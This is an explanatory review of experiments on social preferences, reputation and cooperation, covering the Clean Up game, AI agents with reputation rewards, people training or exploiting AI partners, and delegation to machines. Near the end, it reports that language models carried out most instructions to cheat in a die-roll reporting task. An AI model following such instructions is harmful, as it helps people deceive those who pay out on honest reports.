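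People at the extremes of altruism cause few problems, since excuses hardly affect them. The agent should be most careful with people who have been moderately generous while others were watching. For many of them, an altruism weight (λ) of 0.51 with no concern for appearances fits their behavior as well as a λ of 0.12 with a strong concern for appearances. The agent can't tell which is right until it has seen how they act when they have an excuse to be selfish.

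## Anonymous and identifiable players in the Clean Up game

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, had groups of people play a video game called Clean Up, both when the players could recognise each other and when they couldn't. They also trained artificial agents to play it, using a reward that depends on reputation and not on how well the other players do.

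### How the game works

Five players share a small two-dimensional world with an orchard and a river. They earn a point for each apple they pick. Pollution builds up in the river, and apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Players can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard to do it, and they earn nothing while they clean.

In the version for people, apples grow at full speed until pollution covers 30 percent of the river. Growth then slows steadily and stops at 60 percent, so at 45 percent apples grow at half speed.

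Each player is tempted to leave the cleaning to the others. Hughes and colleagues tested whether the game creates this temptation by comparing players who spent at least 76 steps of an episode cleaning with those who spent fewer.

| Who cleaned | Whose apples | Average number of apples |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Each player | 110 |
| One player | The cleaner | 150 |
| Four players | The player who didn't clean | 466 |
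| All five | Each player | 372 |

A player who left the cleaning to the other four got 93 more apples than players in groups where everyone cleaned. But a lone cleaner did better than players in groups where nobody cleaned, so even a selfish player has a reason to clean when no one else will. These figures come from different episodes, and some groups may have been more skilled at the game. Still, they suggest that cleaning isn't always a sacrifice, so we can't infer an altruism weight from it as directly as from a gift in a dictator game.

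### What people did when others could recognise them

Hughes and colleagues recruited 120 participants, with an average age of 21.5, through University College London. The participants were split into 24 groups of five, and every group played seven two-minute episodes in each of two conditions. Half of the groups started with each condition. Participants earned £15 plus half a penny per point. The instructions called the pollution "dirt" to avoid prompting concern for the environment.

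In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of the five had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players all looked the same, and participants saw only their own bar.

Groups spent an average of 396 steps per episode cleaning when identifiable, 18 percent more than the 337 they spent when anonymous. Identifiability also raised their earnings by 25 percent, from 982 to 1,227 points.

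The F values were 199.4 for cleaning and 89.4 for earnings. An F value compares the difference between conditions with the variation that the conditions don't explain, so a high value means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is large. A separate analysis estimated the gain in earnings at 245 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 144 to 339.

Anonymous groups did 85 percent as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80 percent as much, so Hughes and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that anonymity "destroys" cooperation. Based on the table above, a group in which nobody cleaned would collect about 550 apples, and one in which everyone cleaned would collect about 1,860. Anonymous groups got about a third of the way from the lower figure to the higher one, and identifiable groups got about halfway.

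An artificial partner trained only on identifiable groups would overestimate how much anonymous groups clean by 18 percent. That error is much smaller than in the original hidden-information experiment, where the share of fair choices fell by half. The effect of identifiability is still easy to detect, which fits Bradley and colleagues' finding that observation matters more in repeated social dilemmas with real consequences.

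McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had already reported this experiment, with the same F values, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, so the two papers are one piece of evidence rather than a finding and its replication.

In a final questionnaire, participants rated on a seven-point scale how concerned they had been about what others thought of their cleaning. The average was 4.03 for the identifiable condition and 1.82 for the anonymous one. This supports an explanation based on social image, although participants had already played both versions and may have guessed what the researchers expected.

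Because the same people played in both conditions, differences between groups of participants can't explain the gap. But the main comparisons use group totals, which don't show whether the people who cleaned most when identifiable also cleaned most when anonymous. Even a comparison of individuals would be hard to interpret, because how much one person cleans depends on how much the other four do.

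### A reward for keeping up with the group

The artificial agents learn by trial and error. Each has its own neural network, which receives an image of the nearby part of the game and information about recent cleaning. An agent's total reward is

r = rₑ + rᵢ

where rₑ is the reward from the game, mostly for apples, and rᵢ is an added reward for reputation:

rᵢ = −α·max(c̄ − c, 0) − β·max(c − c̄, 0)

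Here c is how much the agent has recently cleaned, and c̄ is the group average. The first term penalizes the agent for cleaning less than average, with a weight α between 2.4 and 3.0, depending on the agent. The second penalizes it for cleaning more than average, with a weight β between 0.16 and 0.20. With α at 2.7 and β at 0.18, an agent 2 units below the average loses 5.4, while one 2 units above loses only 0.36.

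Hughes and colleagues interpret the large penalty as a dislike of having a worse reputation than others, and the small one as a dislike of being taken advantage of. They base this on competitive altruism, the theory that people try to appear more generous than others because generous people make attractive partners.

The formula has the same form as Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion model, but it compares players' cleaning instead of their payoffs. It doesn't include the apples that other players collect, so these agents have no altruism weight.

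Neither penalty can add to an agent's reward, so cleaning is never rewarding in itself. Both are zero if nobody cleans, because everyone is then average. The penalties can therefore encourage cleaning only after some agent has started, perhaps by accident. The others are then below average and lose reward until they clean too, which makes more apples grow. Hughes and colleagues report that the penalties are small compared with the reward from apples once training is complete. They think the penalties mainly help the group discover the benefits of cleaning.

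To represent anonymity, the researchers added a lot of noise to the information about cleaning. They kept some of this information because people can see what nearby players are doing even when everyone is anonymous. With this noise, an agent can't tell reliably whether it cleans more or less than average, so it no longer learns from the penalties when to clean.

### How well the agents match people

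| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning, per group | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Points, per group | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The agents respond to anonymity in the same direction as people, but more strongly. When they were identifiable, the agents cleaned 41 percent more and earned 78 percent more. The two versions of the game used different episode lengths and growth rates, so the levels aren't directly comparable.

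Matching the direction of the human result is a weak test of the model, because the researchers added noise to the information that the reputation reward uses. The size of the gap presumably depends on how much noise they added. They also trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition, with 100 million steps per agent, whereas people switched from one condition to the other within an hour. The model therefore doesn't show how a single agent would adjust when it becomes anonymous.

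The agents behave differently in the two conditions, although their weights α and β come from the same ranges and only the information changes. An observer who assumed that the agents had an altruism weight would conclude that the identifiable ones cared more about others, but neither population cares about others at all.

Turn-taking is a more demanding test because the researchers did not program it directly. Each time a player entered the river to clean, the researchers counted how many other turns had passed since that player's last turn. A group scores 1 if its five players rotate in strict order and 0 if one player does all the cleaning.

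The reward formula favours rotation. An agent that has just cleaned has done more than average and the others less, which gives them a reason to go next. Past cleaning loses half its weight after about 23 steps, so an agent can't rely on it for long. Hughes and colleagues add that turn-taking is easy to learn, because apples soon become scarce when a player leaves the river unless someone else starts cleaning. Dividing the river into territories could also work, but agents that begin by moving at random are unlikely to discover it.

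The evidence for turn-taking in people is weaker than the paper suggests. If each of the five players were equally likely to enter the river next, regardless of who went last, the score would average about 0.59. The human groups scored 0.58 when anonymous and 0.62 when identifiable, so their order was close to random. The score also rises when more players share the cleaning, even if they follow no order. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, so they rotated clearly more than chance would predict.

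Groups with higher turn-taking scores also earned more. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for 71 of the 245 points that people gained from being identifiable, and for 124 of the 265 that agents gained. This doesn't show that turn-taking caused the gain, because groups that cooperate well may share the work more evenly for other reasons.

### Agents with a fixed concern for others

Earlier researchers had made agents cooperate in Clean Up by giving them fixed social preferences. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. Since players pick apples at different times, the researchers compared running totals of each player's recent rewards. The game gave every agent the others' totals.

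Ordinary agents failed to keep the river clean. Groups of five agents with a penalty for being ahead did much better, and two of the five regularly did a lot of cleaning. An agent that picks apples while others clean gets ahead and loses reward, and it can fix this fastest by cleaning, which lets the others eat more. The penalty stopped helping when the researchers delayed it. A penalty for being behind didn't help in Clean Up, but it did help in a game about overharvesting, where it led agents to punish those who took too much.

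The 2018 agents also played simple versions of the dictator game, in which pressing a button moved, added or removed apples. Agents penalized for being ahead gave apples away even when this left them with fewer. Agents penalized for being behind removed a richer player's apples, although they gained none.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used social value orientation, expressed as an angle. They calculated the current angle from the average reward of the other players, r̄, and the agent's own reward, r:

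θ = arctan(r̄ / r)

The angle is 0° when the agent gets everything, 45° when it gets the same as the others' average, and 90° when the others get everything. Each agent has a fixed target angle θ*, and its utility is

U = r − w·|θ* − θ|

where w is the weight on reaching the target.

Groups from populations with a uniform target of 0° or 45° earned almost nothing in Clean Up. Populations with a uniform target of 90° earned 564 on average, but a few agents received most of the reward. Populations with varied targets averaging 75° earned 1,939 and shared it more equally. Within one such population, agents with higher targets cleaned more. These agents' targets are therefore lasting traits that help to predict their behaviour, at least within the game in which they learned.

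Hughes and colleagues (2025) argue that anonymity shouldn't affect agents with inequity aversion or social value orientation, because both preferences depend on how rewards are distributed, regardless of who receives them. If that is right, neither kind of agent can reproduce the gap between anonymous and identifiable people.

None of the three papers tested this argument. The two earlier papers didn't vary anonymity, and the 2025 paper didn't run those agents in its two conditions. The argument is convincing as long as agents can see what everyone has earned, but the human players saw only their own earnings and had to judge how others were doing by watching them.

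Under those conditions, anonymity could affect an inequity-averse agent. Suppose the agent has eaten 10 apples. The other four players may have eaten 10 each, or two may have eaten 20 and two none. The average is 10 in both cases, so an agent with a social value orientation gets the same reward. An inequity-averse agent is penalised only in the second case. If the players all look alike, the agent may be unable to tell these cases apart, because it can't keep count of what each one has eaten.

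In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) came closer to the human situation by hiding agents' rewards from one another. Each agent learns which events reward it, then uses this to estimate how much the same events reward others. In five-player Clean Up, agents using these estimates cooperated about as well as agents that could see the true rewards.

Inequity aversion even worked better with estimated rewards when agents also predicted each player's future earnings. A player who has just cleaned looks badly off if only past apples count, even though more apples are about to grow. In the most successful version, each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. Agents that added the others' true rewards to their own collected the most in total of any in the study, but the poorest agent in the group got nothing.

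Inequity aversion with these predictions stopped working when agents saw only the area around them. Mohamed and colleagues traced the failure to the predictions, since the estimates of current rewards were as accurate as before. So what an agent can see may change its behaviour even when its social preference stays fixed. But during training, every agent received a separate record of what each of the others saw and did, so the study doesn't test anonymity. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combines altruism with a concern for equality, but its agents also know what everyone earns. It is therefore still an open question whether fixed social preferences could produce the human anonymity effect.

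### Other explanations for the human result

Unlike anonymous players, identifiable players could recognise each other and also learned how much everyone had cleaned. People who are willing to do their share if others do theirs may have cleaned more because they could see others cleaning, even if they didn't care what anyone thought of them. About 94 percent of participants said they had paid attention to the five bars in the identifiable condition, compared with about a third for the single bar in the anonymous condition.

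The agents' reward has the same ambiguity. It depends on what an agent can see of the others' cleaning, not on what they can see of its own. An agent would get the same penalties if its own cleaning were hidden, as long as it could still see the others'. The formula could therefore describe either a wish to conform or a concern for reputation. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms might explain the human results.

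Players may also have had selfish reasons to build a reputation. They met the same four people in seven episodes per condition, so a player who cleaned could hope that others would do the same later. Players could also fine each other, giving up 4 points to deduct 40 from the target. Fines were available in both conditions, but different colours make it easier to remember who deserves one. The dictator game rules out both the hope of reciprocation and the fear of fines.

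Both the model and the experiment also assume which behaviour is admirable. The agents receive a measure of cleaning and a penalty based on it, so they don't have to discover that cleaning earns a good reputation. The bars gave people a similar hint by showing only cleaning. If the bars had shown how many apples each player had picked, identifiable players might have competed to pick the most.

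## How people behave when a machine is learning from them or playing with them

The people in Clean Up played only with one another, and the artificial agents trained separately. When people work with an agent, they may act differently because it is learning from them, because they are sharing with it, or because they can let it act for them. Most experiments on this use games other than the dictator game.

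### Turning down money to teach a machine

A responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game gives up money, since both players then get nothing. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people reject low offers more often when an AI is learning from them. In their first experiment, 213 participants each responded to 24 offers online, half from other people and half from an AI. Each offer gave the responder $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted anything below $4 as unfair.

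About half of the participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, with more money at stake. In every round, they saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". They rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p = 0.01) but accepted fair offers about as often.

These participants may just have wanted better offers for themselves in the later session, so the second experiment, with 335 participants, added a group whose AI would make offers only to other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training an AI for themselves (p = 0.69), and both groups rejected more of them than the control group (p < 0.001).

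Treiman and colleagues show the rejection rates only in charts, but their test statistics give a rough idea of the differences. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the training group rejects more unfair offers than a randomly chosen person from the control group. The calculation assumes that individual rejection rates follow a bell curve, which can only be approximately true.

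| Experiment | Whom the AI would face later | Difference from control group, in standard deviations | Chance of rejecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The participant | 0.36 | 60% |
| Second | The participant | 0.62 | 67% |
| Second | Other people | 0.69 | 69% |

Rejecting an offer cost very little. The researchers picked one of the 24 rounds at random and paid each participant 5 percent of what they had earned in it. Rejecting $3 therefore cost 15 cents if that round was picked, or about 0.6 cents on average. People might do less to teach an AI if doing so cost them more.

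Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same basic result in five experiments, that participants rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports that the effect held even in a version where no participant would ever encounter the trained AI.

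The researchers later invited participants to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained an AI kept up the behaviour they had adopted while training it, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit. Some may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or may not have believed that the training had stopped. Telling people that an AI is no longer learning from them may not be enough to restore their usual behaviour.

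### Why people reject more offers

In Washington University in St. Louis's account of the experiment, Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, warned that participants may not have been thinking about the AI's future behaviour. The experiment might only have strengthened their natural urge to reject unfair offers.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, had participants train an AI to respond to offers by accepting or rejecting offers themselves. In a later session, either the participants or other people would make offers to the AI. Participants who would make those offers themselves could earn the most by accepting every low offer, because this paid them now and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. But across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers. The researchers concluded that people rely more on intuition than deliberation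 when they train an AI.

These results count against greed as an explanation more strongly than they support intuition. Someone could deliberately reject unfair offers because they want the AI to refuse stingy proposers, even if this costs them money. Others may not have realized that their answers could affect their later earnings.

Being watched could also explain part of the effect. In the 2023 experiments, only the training groups saw the webcam picture, so they differed from the control group both in what they knew about the AI and in how often they were reminded that it was recording their choices. Pictures of eyes don't reliably make people more generous, but these participants were also told that their choices were being used. A useful control group would see the same picture and learn that the researchers were recording their choices for some purpose other than training an AI.

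The wish to train an AI for other people's benefit seems weaker in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game. In *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and intergenerational responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), dictators' choices trained an algorithm that then made decisions affecting later participants. Knowing this made dictators choose equal splits more often, but only when the algorithm's decisions could also harm them. The difference may be because ultimatum responders are often already angry about a low offer, so training the AI gives them another reason to reject it.

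### What the AI would conclude

Suppose an agent tries to infer a person's social preferences from the offers they reject. A responder who gets s dollars out of 10 is behind the proposer by 10 − 2s. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting is worth s − α(10 − 2s) and rejecting is worth nothing, so the responder rejects when

α > s / (10 − 2s)

Under the simple altruism formula, accepting is worth s + λ(10 − s), so the responder rejects when

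λ < −s / (10 − s)

| Rejected offer | Dislike of being behind (α) | Altruism weight (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | Above 0.13 | Below −0.11 |
| $2 | Above 0.33 | Below −0.25 |
| $3 | Above 0.75 | Below −0.43 |

A person might normally reject an offer of $2 but accept $3, yet reject both when training an AI. An agent that uses inequity aversion would estimate an α above 0.75 and infer that the person cares more about equality than they usually do. An agent that uses an altruism weight would infer that the person is spiteful and would pay at least 43 cents to take a dollar away from someone else. But the person may only have wanted the AI to treat other people fairly.

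The AI has changed the behaviour it is meant to learn. Collecting more choices of the same kind won't correct the error, because people make all of them knowing that the AI is learning. Researchers could estimate the effect by telling only some people, chosen at random, that their choices will train an AI. They would need to compare different people, since anyone who has already trained an AI may keep behaving as if they still were.

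Sometimes an agent should do what people are deliberately teaching it to do. One of the researchers told Government Technology that she quickly swipes past some videos so that social media algorithms will show her fewer like them. Her swipe shows what she wants the algorithm to do, though it may not show how interesting she finds the video. An algorithm that chooses her videos should therefore follow the swipe, but an algorithm that predicts what she would watch if nobody were learning from her should not rely on it.

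### Taking advantage of a machine

A machine can also be the partner whose earnings depend on what a person does. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) studied this with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the group's earlier research.

Some participants played a trust game. The first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who could then choose 70 points each or keep 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Others played a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. They got 70 points each if both cooperated and 30 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 100.

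| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the second player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Repaid trust | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The clearest evidence comes from the second player in the trust game, who already knows that the first player has cooperated. Repaying trust reduces the second player's own payoff by 30 points and gives the partner 70, so under the simple formula it requires an altruism weight λ above about 0.43. Three-quarters of Americans repaid trust when their partner was human, but only a third did when it was an AI.

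The Americans trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a person, and most expected it to cooperate. But they were more willing to take advantage of it than of a person. Those who did felt little guilt, an average of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 among Japanese participants who did the same.

The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is weaker. The difference between 49 and 36 percent in the US has a p-value of 0.028 in the researchers' one-sided test, which would be about 0.055 in a two-sided one. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate difference in how people in Japan treat machines and humans. But the gap between human and AI partners in the trust game was significantly smaller in Japan than in the US (p = 0.006).

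The researchers collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. They told participants that the AI was being developed to be sensitive to outcomes much as humans are. It actually chose at random, cooperating at the same rate as people had in the same role.

People still treat newer AI systems differently from human partners. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* compares how people treated AI and human partners in five games, including a trust game and an ultimatum game. In all five, people facing an AI made choices that lowered payoffs. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, which found that people generally act more selfishly with computers and try to exploit them.

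The ultimatum game gives less consistent results. Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference in how people responded to offers from an AI and from a human in either of their 2023 experiments. They cite several earlier studies in which people accepted unfair offers more often from machines than from humans, and one in which people accepted them less often. They suggest that their participants may have cared less about who made the offer because they played online and saw only a silhouette.

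### Caring less or having no audience

When someone keeps all 100 points instead of sharing them with an AI, usually no person loses money. There is also no human partner to feel disappointed or think badly of the person who kept the points. Either fact could explain why people share less with machines.

The first explanation is compatible with a stable altruism weight. Even someone with a λ of 1 has no reason to give money to a program that can't use it. On this view, the Americans who took advantage of the AI may care about people as much as those who repaid it do, and the question is why a third of Americans repaid it. Some may have returned the favour out of habit, and others may have thought that someone would receive the AI's earnings.

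Other experiments suggest that the lack of an audience matters too. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes work by Cohn and others (2022) in which people reporting coin tosses cheated about three times as much when interacting with a machine instead of a person. Not having to lie to a person could explain the difference. Caring less about the machine can't, because the money for false reports came from the researchers in both cases.

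People also appear to care who gets the money. In a laboratory bargaining experiment with a GPT-based agent, responders were significantly more willing to accept unfair offers from the agent when its earnings might benefit another participant, so that rejecting an offer could cost a person money.

A dictator game could test both explanations at once. The dictator would decide how much to give to a machine, which would pass the money to a person who never learned about the game. If dictators gave as much as they give to an ordinary recipient, the lack of a human partner to judge them couldn't explain why people give less to machines. Another version could have a person watch the dictator's choice while the money went to nobody.

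People might share less with an agent because they think nobody loses, or because nobody they know will find out. If the agent acts for someone else, it could tell them whose money is at stake, but this would help less in the second case.

Dealing with machines may also affect how people later treat each other. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* cites experiments in which people became less willing to punish an unfair person after dealing with an unfair algorithm in a dictator game. The experiments included no fair or neutral algorithm for comparison, so the cause could have been the unfair treatment or simply dealing with a machine.

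### A simulation of mixed groups

In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) study how machines could make a whole population fairer by simulating an ultimatum game with 100 human proposers and 100 human responders. Proposers offered either half of the money or a tenth, and responders either insisted on half or accepted a tenth. The simulated people tended to copy others in the same role who earned more.

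The researchers then added AI agents that followed fixed rules. Strict AI responders, which rejected any offer below half, were more effective at making people fair than generous AI proposers, which always offered half. When people were most inclined to copy success, about 58 strict responders were enough to make both human groups fair. Generous proposers had no effect in that case.

Strict responders give proposers a reason to offer more by making low offers less profitable. Generous proposers pay every responder the same, so a responder gains nothing by insisting on half. Song and colleagues also tried AI proposers that predicted what each responder would accept and offered half only to those who insisted on it. These agents made accepting low offers costly, and about eight of them were enough.

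The simulation assumes that these AI proposers' predictions about their partners are always right, and that people copy successful machines as readily as successful people. Both assumptions are doubtful because people can behave differently with a machine. The study had no human participants, so it suggests designs worth testing but provides no evidence about how people would respond.

### Letting a machine do it

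Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people are less honest when they use a machine to act for them. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for each point reported. Honest reporting paid 35 cents in total, while reporting a six every time paid 60 cents.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. Some gave the machine a rule for each possible roll. Others trained it by choosing one of three sets of examples, which were honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest. A third group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar.

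| How participants reported | Honest, approximately | Honest if they had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% | Almost 0% |
| Gave a rule for each roll | 75% | Almost 0% |
| Chose a set of examples | 50% | 33% |
| Set a dial | 15% | 14% |

Köbis and colleagues predicted that people would cheat more when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly how. Cheating this way resembles willful ignorance, because someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about the false reports that will follow.

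The 15 percent is hard to interpret, though. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have looked just as dishonest. Someone who chose the middle may also have seen it as a compromise between two reasonable goals. The main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the categories can't explain the whole effect.

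Honesty fell from 95 to 75 percent when people had to state a rule for each roll. The researchers hadn't predicted this drop, and vague instructions can't explain it. People may find it easier to tell a machine to lie than to enter each false number themselves.

These experiments measure honesty rather than sharing, because the researchers provided the money and no other participant lost any. A later study in the same paper is closer to sharing, because participants had to report money they had earned, and 35 percent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended to declare 85.0 percent of their earnings when they wrote instructions for another person and 82.9 percent when they wrote for a machine. The difference was statistically significant, but it would cost the charity less than one cent for each dollar earned. In the die-roll task, people did not ask machines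 to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans to.

However, language models carried out about 60 to 95 percent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, while human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have replaced, so the exact rates are out of date. But the same instruction can still lead to different results depending on whether a person or a model receives it, so an agent that observes only the results can't infer how honest the person giving the instruction was.

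Delegation can also reduce giving in the dictator game. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people could have another person make the dictator's choice for them. They tended to pick whoever would give the least, and donations fell. The paper itself found the opposite when people delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Contributing in that game also protects a person's own money, so the game isn't a direct test of whether a dictator would use a machine as an excuse.

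Delegating to a machine may be a poor excuse for selfishness if other people don't accept it. Two experiments with 2,658 people in Britain and the US used Krupka and Weber's rating method to study language models that divide money on a person's behalf. When the recipient couldn't reject an offer, people rated offers from machines as less appropriate than offers from humans, although the most common rating didn't change. In the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject an offer, they rated rejecting a machine's offer as more appropriate than rejecting a human's. These ratings show what people approve of, but not how much a dictator would tell a machine to give.

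### How these effects change an estimate

An agent that uses these choices to predict how people treat each other could make errors in either direction.

| What the person is doing | Likely error | How well the result replicates |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting offers while training an AI | Dislike of being behind (α) too high, altruism weight (λ) too low | Consistently, but in experiments by one research team |
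| Sharing with a machine | λ too low | Well in Western countries, but much less clearly in Japan |
| Giving a machine vague instructions | Honesty too low | Twice in the same paper, with the same die-roll task |

These errors may not cancel out when the same machine learns from people and plays with them. An American might try to teach the machine fairness by rejecting its unfair offers, then take advantage of it when it cooperates. An agent that used an altruism weight would treat both choices as evidence that this person cares little about others, even though neither choice may have hurt another person.
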